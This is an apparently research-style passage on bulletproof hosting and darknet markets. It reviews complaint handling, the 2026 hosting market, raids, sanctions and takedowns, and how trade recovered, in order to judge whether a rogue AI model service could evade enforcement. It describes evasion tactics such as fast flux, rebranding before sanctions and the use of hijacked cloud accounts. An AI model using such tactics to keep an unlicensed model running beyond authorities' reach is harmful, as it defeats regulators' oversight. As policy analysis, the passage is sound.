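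Other cases fit this explanation. The host sent 93 notifications after Level 3, a large network that exchanged traffic with it, forwarded complaints, possibly because it feared losing the connection. It also acted against outgoing DDoS attacks, which slowed its own network. It ignored most copyright holders but gave customers 12 to 24 hours to deal with complaints from BREIN, the Dutch anti-piracy organisation, telling them "we cannot afford problems with these people". When representatives of the English Premier League kept complaining, it offered to move the customer to a "more offshore" address. It had to reconsider this practice after the league took legal action in 2018.

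Government pressure had a similar effect. The share of child abuse reports that led to a notification rose to 66% in 2019 and 85% in 2020, as the Dutch justice ministry pressed hosting companies to act. Bijmans and colleagues think this pressure probably led the host to set up its takedown website.

But fear can't be the whole explanation, because most reports from Netcraft and PhishLabs led to notifications even though neither had an obvious way to disconnect the host. Both check their reports carefully and send detailed evidence, which makes the reports easier to handle. Netcraft also checks later whether the page has gone. The study can't separate the effect of good evidence from the effect of a threat. It also covers only one host, in a country with a functioning legal system, and Bijmans and colleagues are reluctant to generalise from it.

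### The market in 2026

The established hosts have weakened since those records were made. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes a market that a few veterans dominated for years. One of them, Alexander Volosovik of Media Land, known online as yalishanda, disappeared from the forums in late April 2026 amid criminal proceedings in Moscow. Another, ccweb, apparently stopped offering its services publicly in mid-2025.

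Smaller sellers are filling the gap. A seller called reming, reportedly a former reseller for yalishanda, now offers a competing service at $80 per domain name. Another, fluxy, opened in March 2026 and has used some of the same infrastructure as yalishanda. Both sell "fast flux", which sends visitors to a site through a constantly changing set of relay machines. A third seller, Otus, takes orders for servers through an automated account on Telegram.

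Yalishanda's fast-flux service ran on rented infrastructure. In April, Intel 471 traced 2,240 of its customers' domains to 179 IP addresses at 19 hosting companies. By June, 1,439 of the domains were still active. About 80% of these (1,156) still led to known yalishanda machines, and another 84 had moved to Cloudflare. Somebody else may have been running the service, or it may have kept working without anyone in charge. The fall in active domains is hard to interpret because many were probably phishing sites that would have disappeared within two months anyway.

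Intel 471 calls the resulting market more fragmented. It bases this judgment on the newcomers it has observed and did not measure market shares, but the judgment seems plausible. TRM Labs estimates that the leading host received less than a fifth of the illicit money it tracked in 2026, which also suggests that no seller dominates. Removing one host will achieve less in such a market. However, the newcomers may be easier to catch, since Intel 471 expects some to have weaker security than the veterans.

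### Would a rogue model service fit this business?

A rogue model service could rent an ordinary server for its website from any of these hosts. If it ran its own copy of a model, it would also need machines with AI chips, and renting those through a reseller would probably work differently because they cost so much more. The eight chips in the earlier rental example cost $11,520 a month, about 79 times the median price of MaxiDed's physical servers that permitted abuse. A single chip, enough for a small model, would cost $1,440 a month, about ten times that median price.

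MaxiDed's customers could afford to lose servers because each was cheap. When an upstream provider cut off a server that allowed forged addresses, the customer typically lost six days of prepaid use, worth about $35 at the median price. Six days on eight AI chips would cost $2,304. A model service that had to move every few weeks could therefore lose a large part of its income, and it would also need time to find new machines.

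The reseller's markup would matter more too. The hypothetical service with 2,000 customers earns $20,000 a month and has $8,480 left after renting its chips directly. A 54% markup would raise the rent to $17,741 and leave $2,259. But a merchant might accept a much smaller markup if the service drew few complaints, since MaxiDed's merchants charged far less for servers that allowed only low-risk abuse.

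It is also unclear whether a merchant of AI servers could find as many suppliers as MaxiDed did. MaxiDed was hard to disrupt because hundreds of companies rented out ordinary servers with few questions. A merchant of AI servers would be as hard to disrupt only if many companies rented them out and checked their customers just as lightly. A company might look more closely at an order for $11,520 than at one for $79, but it has little financial reason to if the customer pays in advance. Confirming who a customer is also doesn't reveal what he will run.

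Criminals sometimes avoid these checks by using other people's accounts. Silent Push describes hosts that illicitly obtain cloud accounts at companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, then map the accounts' addresses to their customers' websites. A model service could try the same, but using eight chips would add $384 a day to the account's bill, which the owner or the cloud company would probably notice sooner than the cost of a small web server.

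Victims would rarely complain about a rogue model service, which would make it harder for the authorities to act against it. A machine that only answers questions leaves little for victims to report or for blocklists to record. If a customer asks the service for malware and uses it, the victim sees the address that the attack came from, which is unlikely to be the model's. A complaint about the service would more likely come from the model's developer or a regulator, and it wouldn't fit easily into any of the categories in *Tickets to Hide*.

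If a developer complained that its weights had been stolen, the Dutch host would probably treat this as a copyright complaint, and it passed on 0.4% of those. When a customer asked in 2016 about American copyright law, the host replied, "DMCA is USA law. We are not in the USA." The host could say the same about a licence that only another country requires. The developer would probably do better with lawyers in the host's own country, as BREIN did.

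A service that made sexual images of children would fall into the category the host took most seriously. But complaints about such images usually cite a web address where the material appears, and a model service might send the images only to the customer who requested them. The complainant would then need other evidence, such as the results of a police investigation.

Spamhaus's method might not carry over well either. Silent Push finds that Spamhaus gives most weight to malware and less to phishing and financial scams, so Spamhaus would probably have to widen its criteria before it listed a network for hosting an unlicensed model. Its threat also worked because thousands of the Dutch host's other customers needed to send email. A company that rents out AI chips may have few customers who need to send email, and an operator with its own machines may have no other customers. Both would still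 need an internet connection, so a warning from an upstream provider could be more effective than a blocklist.

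## What happened when hosts were raided, disconnected or sanctioned?

Raids and disconnections have usually put the targeted host out of business, but much of the abuse it supported has resumed elsewhere. When McColo, a Californian host, lost its internet connection in November 2008, spam fell by around 60–70% and took about four months to recover. Sanctions alone achieved much less. The Russian hosts Aeza and Media Land kept operating after Western governments sanctioned them, and a third host, Stark Industries, moved its business to a new company before the sanctions against it took effect. The new company lost more than 800 servers a year later because they were in the Netherlands. When the operators and servers are both in an uncooperative jurisdiction, foreign authorities have occasionally succeeded, mostly when a suspect travelled or his own government had a reason to act.

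| Host | Action | What stopped | What ran afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo | Disconnection by upstream providers, November 2008 | The host, and most spam | Spam at its old level after about four months |
| CyberBunker | Raid and seven arrests, September 2019 | The host | No sign that it reopened |
| Unnamed Dutch host | Seizure of about 250 machines, November 2025 | Thousands of virtual servers | Not publicly known |
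| Zservers | Sanctions, then seizure of 127 servers, February 2025 | The seized servers | Not publicly known |
| Aeza | US sanctions, July 2025 | Little that outsiders could see | Its addresses, through a front company, within weeks |
| Media Land | Sanctions by three countries, November 2025 | Little that outsiders could see | A service for over 2,000 customer domains, five months later |
| Stark Industries | EU sanctions, May 2025, then seizure of over 800 servers, May 2026 | The old brand, then the servers | The same business under a new brand until the seizure |
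| Virtualine | Domain seizure, October 2026 | Its home page | At least one customer's site, on the day of the announcement |

### Disconnecting McColo

McColo's servers were in San Jose, but Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* places whoever ran it in Moscow. Its customers included the controllers of several large botnets, and Spamhaus and others had complained about the company for years. In November 2008 the Washington Post showed the results of an investigation to McColo's two upstream providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, and both cut it off without a court order.

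*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) explains that spam fell so suddenly because McColo had hosted the control servers for six major botnets. The hijacked computers were still infected, but nobody could tell them what to send.

McColo came back online four days later, when a bandwidth reseller, apparently unaware that it had been cut off, connected it to the European carrier Telia. The botnets began sending spam again, but Telia cancelled the connection within hours. Spamhaus soon reported that some of the control servers' work was moving to hosts in Russia.

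Estimates of the fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus measured about 60%, and Google's *2008* (2009) gives 70%. Much of the disagreement came from people counting spam at different points, because blocklists stopped most botnet spam before it reached any other filter.

Suppose a mail system receives 100 spam messages, 80 of them from botnets, and its blocklist stops 75 of those 80. The other 25 messages reach the next filter. If botnet spam then falls by three quarters, the system receives 40 messages instead of 100, a drop of 60%, but about 21 reach the next filter, a drop of only 15%. Someone who counted spam at that filter would have concluded that closing McColo had little effect on spam.

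Clayton found the same effect in real data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Blocklists caught a smaller share of the remaining spam once McColo was gone. Messages to nonexistent addresses, which had reached 900,000 on some days, fell to about 50,000 a day.

By the second half of March 2009, spam had returned to its level before the McColo shutdown, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009). It grew by an average of 1.2% a day that quarter, enough to double in about two months. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009), which used a security company's data on senders, also found that the volume recovered, although 87% of the regions that sent spam initially sent less.

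McColo never really came back, but the spammers recovered without it. If spam rose steadily from 30% of its old level to 100% over 18 weeks, the disconnection still prevented about six weeks' worth of spam, in exchange for two companies losing a customer. Four months' relief is clearly worthwhile for spam, because every message not sent is a small gain. If the worry is one customer with a dangerous purpose, the delay helps only if somebody uses it to find that customer.

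Later disconnections reduced spam for less time. Spam recovered in less than a month after another host, 3FN, went down in 2009, and in two days after the loss of Real Host, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Google describes this as diminishing returns. A year earlier, it had suggested that spammers were rebuilding their botnets to survive another shutdown like McColo's, which would explain the trend. But McColo may also have been exceptional, because so many large botnets had their control servers there. Closing a host that carries less of the trade would have a smaller and shorter effect even if spammers had not adapted.

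The anti-spam community turned its attention to the botnets themselves, with results that belong to a later section.

### Raiding the CyberBunker

CyberBunker was about as well protected physically as a host can be. It occupied a former NATO bunker in Traben-Trarbach, western Germany, with iron doors and five underground floors. Its customers included Flugsvamp, a darknet market that prosecutors linked to around 90% of Sweden's online drug trade, according to *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021), a study of the host's traffic.

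None of this kept the police out. In September 2019, after a five-year investigation, about 600 officers raided the site. They seized about 200 servers, according to DW's *Darknet cybercrime servers hosted in NATO bunker*. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reported seven arrests and noted that police had closed a bunker host belonging to at least two of the men once before. That earlier raid had no lasting consequences for them and evidently did not deter them.

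This time the court sent seven of the eight defendants to prison. The ringleader received five years and nine months. Six others received from two years and four months to four years and three months, according to DW, and the eighth defendant got a suspended sentence. Prosecutors had charged the group with complicity in more than 240,000 offences by customers. The judges convicted them of forming a criminal organisation but acquitted them of aiding those offences, because the prosecution hadn't proved that the defendants knew about each one. A prosecutor would probably have the same difficulty with the operators of a chatbot that thousands of strangers use.

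The seized servers led police to fewer customers than they might have hoped. *darknet operators of cyber bunker convicted and sentenced in germany* reports the chief prosecutor saying that his office had to stop most of the follow-up cases because it could not identify the customers. Seized disks can't reveal customers' names if the host never asked for them.

After the raid on CyberBunker, the defendants sold about 2,300 of its internet addresses to help pay their lawyers, as a researcher recounts in The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 8.8.20* (2020). The buyer let the SANS Institute, an American security training organisation, receive traffic sent to those addresses for a while. Nine months after the raid, infected computers were still trying to contact control servers that no longer existed, according to Dark Reading's *Cybercrime Infrastructure Never Really Dies*. A server that the SANS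 Internet Storm Center set up also received visits meant for phishing pages.

Dark Reading's headline is a little misleading, because traffic to CyberBunker's addresses doesn't mean that the criminals were still operating. An infected computer keeps contacting a defunct address until someone removes the malware, so measuring CyberBunker's survival by this traffic would greatly overestimate it. But the new owner of such addresses might be able to take control of some infected machines, so it matters who buys them.

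### The Dutch seizure of November 2025

In November 2025, the Dutch police seized about 250 physical machines from a host, more than the German police had seized at CyberBunker. According to heise, the host had appeared in more than 80 investigations since 2022, and the police said that all its customers were criminals.

Police also said that nobody could commit further crimes through the seized infrastructure, but the customers may have rented other servers. The police didn't name the host, which makes it hard for outsiders to follow what happened next. Nobody appears to have published data on how many customers reappeared, or where.

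Customers with backups elsewhere could presumably start again on another company's servers within days. For those without backups, a raid can be much worse than a disconnection. After the raid on Stark's successor in May 2026, its customers received a message that the data on their servers could not be recovered. McColo's customers, whose host was disconnected, by contrast had a few hours online to move their data.

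### Sanctions on Zservers, Aeza and Media Land

Sanctions freeze a target's assets and forbid people in the countries that impose them to do business with it, but they don't take its servers offline. A sanctioned host in Russia can keep running as long as it has suppliers who aren't bound by the sanctions, don't know about them or don't care.

The customers of Zservers, a Russian host, included the ransomware groups Conti and LockBit. The United States, Britain and Australia announced sanctions on the company and two alleged operators on 11 February 2025. Two days later, the Dutch police announced that they had taken 127 of its servers offline at a data centre in Amsterdam (Kovacs, *127 Servers of Bulletproof Hosting Service Zservers Seized by Dutch Police*).

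The sanctions probably didn't cause the seizure, since the investigation had begun a year earlier. Police could act because Zservers, a Russian company, kept machines in Amsterdam. They made no arrests and didn't say what share of Zservers' machines they had seized with the 127.

Aeza had a much easier time. The US Treasury sanctioned it in July 2025, and within about three weeks the security company Silent Push saw blocks of Aeza's addresses moving to a network called Hypercore. The Treasury sanctioned Hypercore too, calling it a front for Aeza, but only in November, about four months after the first sanctions. Aeza could presumably have moved again, since a host can get a new network number within days.

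The November sanctions also covered Media Land. Britain sanctioned the company's director, Alexander Volosovik, and three of his associates, according to the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*. According to Martin, American prosecutors charged three alleged operators and put the victims' losses at about $62 million.

The agency said that the sanctions would inhibit the hosts' ability to plan, launch and make money from crime. The sanctions may have raised Media Land's costs, but they didn't close it. Five months later, in April 2026, Volosovik's service still had the 2,240 customer domains that Intel 471 traced. Without a count from before the sanctions, we can't tell whether the business had shrunk. A criminal case in Moscow, rather than the sanctions, apparently removed Volosovik from the forums that month.

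### How Stark Industries changed its name

Stark Industries Solutions appeared two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and quickly became a source of large DDoS attacks on European targets. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes how the sanctions against it went wrong.

Stark connected to the internet mainly through PQHosting, owned by the Moldovan brothers Ivan and Yuri Neculiti, and MIRhosting, a provider in the Netherlands run by Andrey Nesterenko. In May 2025 the European Union sanctioned the brothers and PQHosting, but not MIRhosting.

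News of the sanctions decision had leaked to the press nearly two weeks earlier. In the meantime, Stark's network moved to a new brand, the.hosting, under a Dutch company called WorkTitans. According to KrebsOnSecurity, Nesterenko and Youssef Zinad controlled WorkTitans, which connected to the wider internet only through MIRhosting. The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* (2026) reports that the physical servers stayed the same. When the sanctions took effect, they applied to companies that no longer held the assets.

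The leak was damaging because it came before the sanctions were in force, when handing over the servers was still an ordinary sale and not something that can be a crime. Nesterenko relies on this distinction, saying that the hardware and customers had gone to WorkTitans before the sanctions appeared and that nobody intended to evade them. But secrecy alone would not have solved the problem, because the sanctions also did not cover the company that carried the traffic.

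On 18 May 2026 the Dutch financial crime agency, FIOD, arrested Nesterenko and Zinad. Investigators searched three businesses and two data centres and seized more than 800 servers. The two men are suspected of making economic resources available, directly or indirectly, to people under EU sanctions, but neither has been convicted. The sanctions had a large effect, but only after a year, and only because the people and machines were in a country that enforced them.

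#### Did the attacks continue in between?

The two sources of evidence on attacks contradict each other. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant examined data on pro-Russian attacks against Danish government bodies between 13 and 19 November 2025, the week of local elections. It reported that WorkTitans and MIRhosting were the networks used most. If that is right, the infrastructure was still in heavy use six months after the sanctions.

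MIRhosting disputes this. The company first said that it had seen no anomalies or spikes in its traffic that week, had received no complaints, and had paused its services to WorkTitans as a precaution. In June 2026 it published a review of its own network data for October and November. It counted 4,468 DDoS anomalies, said all were incoming attacks on addresses it carries, and reported no attack traffic leaving the network. Nobody has independently verified the data. The company also argues that it only provides infrastructure and that what customers do with their servers should not be attributed to it.

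Both accounts could be partly true. A search for spikes in volume finds floods of traffic, but it could miss attacks made of many modest requests, or servers that coordinate attacks launched from elsewhere. De Volkskrant's ranking shows which networks the attackers used most, but it doesn't show that the people running those networks knew about the attacks. Independent measurements from the attacked websites or a large carrier could help settle the matter, but none seem to be public.

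The seizure is weak evidence that the pro-Russian group NoName057(16) rebuilt quickly after police across Europe took down 100 servers it used in July 2025. The Next Web draws that inference because 800 servers were seized less than a year later, but those servers served all of a hosting company's customers, and no published figure shows how many of them the group used.

### Seizing only Virtualine's domain

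On 27 October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced that a court had authorised the seizure of virtualine.net, a bulletproof host's domain (*"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation*, 2026). Visitors to the host's home page now see a police notice. The authorities named no operators and announced no charges.

The announcement shows that seizing a host's domain may stop little. Virtualine had helped one customer, a forum that sold sexual images of adults and children, build a new site for its material. The Department of Justice wrote that Virtualine "hosts this new website to this day". The customer's site has its own address, so the seizure of virtualine.net did not affect it.

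From March 2026, Virtualine advertised an "additional protection plan" for customers who had attracted an official police request. The company promised to move such a customer's server to a shell company with no visible link to Virtualine and switch it back on. Nobody has shown that the plan worked after the seizure. Wes (2026), in *[GAME THEORY] The Criminal Host Sold a Recovery Plan*, writing for a security company a week later, found no evidence that any customer's server had been restored.

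Wes also points out that a forum that used Virtualine could turn up at another host even if Virtualine had not survived. Virtualine may have moved it, or the forum's owners may have restored their own backup on a server they rented themselves. Conversely, a host's closure would not prove that a model service had ended, since its operators could keep moving to new hosts.

Virtualine may have lost more than its domain. Dutch police took about 50 servers from the data centre in Limburg on the day of the domain seizure, and Nieuws.nl's *Politie neemt servers in beslag bij internationaal onderzoek* (2026) reports that the FBI and German police, who also worked on the Dutch case, seized cryptocurrency. The Dutch didn't name the host. Gore-Langton noted that no one had confirmed a connection between the two cases, although the Americans had thanked the Dutch for their help with Virtualine. The Russian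 trade publication CNews' *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026) states that Virtualine lost most of its servers, but CNews may have assumed that the two cases were one.

Virtualine may still be operating. According to Kapko, TRM Labs, which traces Virtualine's payments, described it as disrupted rather than shut down, and pointed out that seizing a domain doesn't prove the operator has stopped working.

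### When the operator and the servers are both out of reach

Most of these hosts had something important in a country willing to act. McColo's servers were in California, Zservers had machines in Amsterdam, and Stark's successor was a Dutch company. An operator who lives in Russia and keeps every server there is a harder target. Foreign governments have tried four main approaches against such operators.

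#### Waiting for the operator to travel

Mihai Ionut Paunescu, a Romanian, rented servers to the criminals behind Gozi, a program that stole bank passwords. Romanian police arrested him at the request of the United States in 2012, but he avoided extradition. Colombian police arrested him in June 2021 as he passed through the Bogotá airport. Colombia extradited him to New York, where he pleaded guilty and received a three-year prison sentence in 2023.

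The legal basis was an ordinary extradition request to the country he was visiting, rather than the one where he lived. This method requires a named suspect, an indictment and a long wait. In this case it took more than eight years, far too long to protect anyone from the service he was running in 2012.

Even a convicted criminal may not serve his full sentence if his government wants him back. In 2014 the Maldives handed the Russian card thief Roman Seleznev, who was there on holiday, to American agents, although it had no extradition treaty with the United States. A court in Seattle sentenced him to 27 years in prison, but he returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in August 2024.

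Arrests of operators who travel abroad also affect those who have not been caught, who must give up foreign holidays or risk arrest. Nobody knows how many people this has discouraged.

#### Sanctioning the suppliers

In November 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Hypercore, along with a Serbian and an Uzbek company that it accused of helping Aeza set up infrastructure under other names. It acted under an executive order, first issued in 2015, that allows it to freeze the property of people who give material support to serious cyberattacks. The Treasury doesn't need a conviction or the cooperation of Serbia or Uzbekistan to do this.

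There seems to be no public evidence on whether Aeza lost capacity as a result. The Stark case is more encouraging because the sanctions let Dutch prosecutors charge alleged suppliers without having to prove that they had taken part in an attack. This approach is strongest against a supplier with something to lose in a country that enforces the sanctions, such as a Dutch data centre rather than a new shell company.

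#### Cutting the connections abroad

The Russian Business Network, a St Petersburg host, was notorious in 2007 for phishing and malware. After months of bad publicity, its addresses disappeared from the internet that November. Researchers soon noticed addresses registered in China that appeared to be related, but these also went offline within days. No court was involved. Carriers can generally refuse traffic under their own contracts and policies, as McColo's carriers did a year later.

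It isn't clear how much outside pressure achieved in this case. The network's owners may themselves have withdrawn the addresses because the name had become a liability, and many of their customers probably moved to other hosts. No one was convicted of running the network.

The method also depends on how the host is connected. Foreign carriers can refuse traffic from a small network that nobody else needs. If the host is a customer of the country's main telephone company, refusing all of that company's traffic would cut off millions of people, so the carriers would have to block the host's individual addresses and update the blocks as the addresses changed. People inside the country could still reach the service.

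#### Breaking in

REvil, a Russian-speaking group that locked victims' files and demanded payment, was one of the most damaging ransomware groups of 2021. It went quiet in July, after an attack that affected up to 1,500 businesses. In September, a member restored its websites from a backup. Reuters reported in October that investigators had already broken into the group's systems, so the backup brought back machines they controlled. The operation involved the FBI, the US military's Cyber Command and a foreign partner. When the member realised, he wrote on a forum that the server was compromised and that someone was looking for him, and the sites went down again.

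The takedown was unusually effective because it turned the group's ability to recover into a weakness. The group never regained its former position, but its affiliates, who carried out most of the attacks, were free to work with other ransomware groups.

The legal basis is the least settled of the four, and the governments didn't publish one. A 2018 US law affirms that the military may carry out secret operations online to defend the country, including in response to attacks by a foreign power, but a criminal gang isn't obviously a foreign power. Countries also disagree about whether breaking into a server on another state's territory violates its sovereignty. A government might accept these legal and diplomatic risks to stop attacks on hospitals and fuel pipelines. The risks would be harder to justify for a website whose offence is operating without a licence, unless officials thought the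 model itself was dangerous.

### Why Russia sometimes acts

Uncooperative jurisdictions sometimes act against their own criminals. In January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, raided 25 addresses linked to the ransomware group REvil and detained 14 people. The FSB said it was responding to information from the United States. Many observers took the arrests as a diplomatic signal, because the US and Russian presidents had discussed ransomware the previous summer and Russia was massing troops near Ukraine at the time of the raids.

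The invasion came six weeks later, and cooperation between the countries broke down. Russian prosecutors pursued the suspects mainly for card fraud. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years. Four more received five years in June 2025 but were released because of the time they had already spent in custody.

Russia had a domestic reason for acting against Aeza. In spring 2025, some months before the American sanctions, Russian police arrested senior figures at the company over hosting BlackSprut, a darknet market that sells drugs to Russians. Aeza was also accused of serving ransomware groups that attacked foreigners, but the Russian case wasn't about that. The arrests evidently didn't close the company, which was still able to move its addresses in July.

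The reasons for the Moscow proceedings against Volosovik are less clear. He had worked openly for about a decade, and the case came to light only months after the sanctions. Western pressure may have made him less useful to whoever had tolerated him, or he may have upset someone in Russia for unrelated reasons.

These are only three cases, but in the two with a visible motive, the Russian state gained a diplomatic opening in one and a case against drug dealers in the other. A request to close a model service because it lacks an American or European licence would offer Russia neither. Russia would probably respond better to evidence that the service had helped someone rob Russian banks.

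## What happened to darknet markets after they were closed?

When police close a darknet market, most of its regular users move to another. Across 24 closures between 2013 and 2019, total trade recovered in nine days on average. In 2017, Dutch police tried to make moving dangerous by secretly running a market called Hansa for 27 days, while users were arriving from AlphaBay, which the FBI had just closed. Some sellers then seem to have abandoned names they had spent years building, but there is no sign that total trade shrank for long. A model service needs no sellers and little reputation, so its customers could probably replace it even more easily, provided somebody else offers a comparable model.

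### How quickly did trade recover?

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti et al., 2019) tracked bitcoin payments to and from 31 markets between June 2011 and July 2019. Chainalysis identified the markets' addresses. The dataset excludes payments to and from exchanges and contains about 133 million transactions. About 8.4 million users had dealt directly with a market.

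Of the 31 markets, 24 closed. About half of those ended in an exit scam, in which the administrators disappear with their customers' money. Police raided nine or ten, and the rest closed voluntarily.

Total trade across the markets fell after each closure, then recovered within nine days on average. The median recovery took only three days, so a few must have taken much longer than nine.

These figures may slightly overstate the markets' recovery. The indicator behind them comes from share trading and compares a 12-week moving average with a 26-week one. It is good at detecting when a decline turns into a rise, which can happen before trade returns to its old level. The total also appears to include Hydra, a Russian-language market that took in about $475 million over the period. Few Western users moved there, but its growth could hide part of a fall in Western trade. The figures could also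 understate the recovery, because a seller who switched from bitcoin to Monero would look like one who had retired.

But the longer trend is the same whichever indicator is used. Weekly trade grew from 2014 until late 2018 despite the closures, and the number of open markets stayed roughly constant because new ones kept appearing.

### Who moved, and where?

ElBahrawy and colleagues counted users as migrants if they started trading on another existing market only after their own had closed. Many users would have stopped anyway, since about 38% of all users in the data made only one transaction, so the researchers estimated how many recent users would normally have come back. Five days after a closure, the number of migrants trading on another market was about 85% of that estimate.

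The users who moved to other markets mattered most to the trade. The median user who moved had sent and received $3,883 in total, ten times as much as the median user who didn't. Casual users were more likely to quit, as they were at Kiwi Farms.

On average, 66% of the users who migrated after a closure went to the same market in the first week, and only 4% spread their trade over several. The most popular destination roughly doubled its share of all darknet trade, to 27%, in about six days. This didn't have to be organised, because buyers and sellers want to be where the other group is, so they tended to pick one of the largest markets still open. That makes their next move predictable, and police who guess it correctly could be in place before they arrive.

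Some users kept dealing with each other directly after their market closed. In *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces*, Nadini, Bracci and colleagues (2021) studied payments that market users made directly to one another. They identified 137,667 stable pairs, which had exchanged $1.5 billion. Across 33 market closures, these pairs carried on almost unaffected, while most other pairs immediately stopped dealing with each other. The bitcoin ledger doesn't show what a payment is for, so some of the stable pairs may be business partners moving money rather than a buyer and a dealer. Even so, closing a market apparently does little to the stable relationships already formed there.

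### Operation Onymous

In November 2014, police from 17 countries closed many Tor sites at once in Operation Onymous, including Silk Road 2, which had opened five weeks after the FBI closed the original Silk Road.

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets*, found that users adapted to the police operation and that its effects were limited in time and scope. Many dealers retired soon afterwards, yet prices didn't rise. The remaining dealers may have easily met the demand, but demand fell, which would also have held prices down. Steady prices are therefore weak evidence that the operation failed.

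The police missed two of the biggest markets, Agora and Evolution, so displaced users could move to those. Evolution's administrators ran off with their customers' money the following March.

Total trade on darknet markets grew after the closures of both Silk Roads, according to Carnegie Mellon University measurements cited in *Lost in the Dream?* (Van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018). The paper also mentions that the sociologist Isak Ladegaard linked this growth to press coverage. Many people may first learn from coverage of a takedown that they can buy drugs online.

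### Operation Bayonet

The next large operation was designed around users' habit of moving to another market when one closed. A tip about the location of Hansa's server led Dutch police to investigate for a year, during which they later traced the server to Lithuania through a bitcoin payment. In June 2017 German police arrested the administrators, and the Dutch copied the servers and took over the site without telling its users.

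In early July the FBI, which had identified AlphaBay's operator through an old email address, took the market offline. It deliberately didn't announce the takedown, because users had seen many exit scams and would probably assume that this was another.

*A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches on Dark Net Markets* (Bradley and Stringhini, 2019) examines posts on two Reddit forums at the time. The most popular theory was an exit scam. Of 132 comments about whether to keep trading, only two came from people who meant to leave for good, and seven from people who wanted a break. Users recommended Hansa more than any other market, partly because they thought its payment system would protect them from theft. So many people tried to join that Hansa had to suspend new accounts temporarily.

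The Dutch had meanwhile turned off the encryption of personal messages so they could read buyers' delivery addresses. According to IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018), they watched about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses. On 20 July the two police forces revealed the operation and closed Hansa.

The police operation had a drawback that an ordinary closure doesn't have, because it let sales on Hansa continue. At 1,000 transactions a day, roughly 27,000 sales went through the site in the 27 days that the police ran it. Hansa banned the opioid fentanyl on 18 July, while under police control, but other drugs stayed on sale. Forum users called the operation hypocritical, with some justification.

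### Did the trick do more damage than a closure?

Van Wegberg and Verburgh studied Dream Market, which became the largest market after the operation. From July, its forum gained more than 60 users a day, up from about 20. The researchers used Grams, a search engine for darknet markets, to find out where each of the 220 sellers who registered on Dream Market in July and August had traded before. Grams could connect two accounts if they shared a username or a PGP key, an encryption key that sellers use to prove they are the same person as before.

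| Where the new Dream Market sellers had traded | Share |
|---|---|
| AlphaBay only | 50% |
| Hansa only | 2% |
| Both | 8% |
| No history found | 40% |

(The text of the study puts AlphaBay at 40%, but its chart and its count of 131 migrants fit 50%. An earlier version of the count, TNO's *Dark Web Solutions*, supports the higher figure.)

About two thirds of the 131 sellers who migrated kept both their name and their key, as sellers had done after earlier closures. Arrivals from AlphaBay levelled off in the last week of July, but sellers with no history began arriving faster right after the police revealed that they had been running Hansa. Van Wegberg and Verburgh suspect that many of these newcomers were old sellers who had abandoned their identities.

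Losing their ratings would hurt sellers, because customers pay more for a good record. When one leading market vanished and sellers had to start again elsewhere without ratings, prices fell by up to 9% on average and took about three months to recover. This temporary loss is a much smaller penalty than a prison sentence.

Van Wegberg acknowledged to The Next Web in 2017 that nobody could prove the newcomers were old sellers. The researchers did identify a handful who had changed both name and key but made a mistake, such as registering the new key with their old email address. However, we don't know what share of new sellers have no history in an ordinary month. The 40% found here would be remarkable if the usual share were 10%, but hardly so if it were 35%. Genuine beginners might also have chosen that moment to start, since two large competitors were gone and drug markets were widely covered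 in the news.

The near absence of sellers from Hansa is just as hard to interpret. They may have taken new identities or quit the business out of fear, or they may already have had accounts on Dream Market. Hansa was also far smaller than AlphaBay, so it had fewer sellers who could move.

Chua found that police impersonation damaged users' trust while an ordinary closure did not, which supports the idea that deception has an effect beyond that of closure alone. Operation Bayonet is an imperfect test of this because the closures of AlphaBay and Hansa weren't independent. On 20 July, about two weeks after AlphaBay disappeared, Hansa's users learned that police had been running the market, and the FBI confirmed its role in closing AlphaBay. Anyone who became more suspicious that day might have been reacting to the impersonation, to the loss of a second market in a month, or to the news that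 police had AlphaBay's records.

Before the police involvement became public, most Reddit commenters who described what they had lost talked about money. Afterwards only 13% did, and many more worried about their data. Some wrote that losing data to the police was worse than losing their coins. Users also struggled to agree on a new market, since the police had been running the last one that everybody recommended and might be running the next. The operation's cleverest effect was probably to give users a reason to distrust the usual advice to choose a popular market.

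Yet about 85% of the forum users who stated a plan still meant to carry on trading, some of them only in small amounts with sellers they already trusted. That share may be too high, since forum users may boast and the most frightened ones presumably stopped posting. But in ElBahrawy and colleagues' data, total darknet trade kept growing for more than a year after Bayonet, so I think the lost trust was a real but temporary nuisance to the trade.

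In 2021, four years after AlphaBay closed, a new market also opened under its name. DarkOwl's *AlphaBay Marketplace Returns* describes it as purportedly the work of the same circle of people. Markets rarely take that long to return, and by then the old customers had settled elsewhere.

### Archetyp, Crimenetwork and Operation TorNado

Archetyp had run for more than five years when police closed it in June 2025, longer than most of the markets in ElBahrawy and colleagues' data. Many of its users moved to Abacus, then the largest Western market, which had its best month of sales that June. In early July Abacus went offline in what looked like an exit scam. Archetyp's users may have lost more money to Abacus's operators than to the police. An influx of customers makes an exit scam more profitable, so a takedown of one market can lead the operators of another to close it.

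Crimenetwork, a German-language market, came back much faster. German police closed it in December 2024 and arrested a suspected administrator, but somebody rebuilt it within days. Police closed the new version in May 2026. The arrest evidently didn't remove everyone able and willing to run the site, and the well-known name was apparently worth reviving despite the police attention its users could expect.

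Other operations have focused on the people who trade. In November 2026 the authorities announced 354 arrests in Operation TorNado. It is too early to know how the arrests affected sales, and the number of arrests alone doesn't show how much of the trade those people handled.

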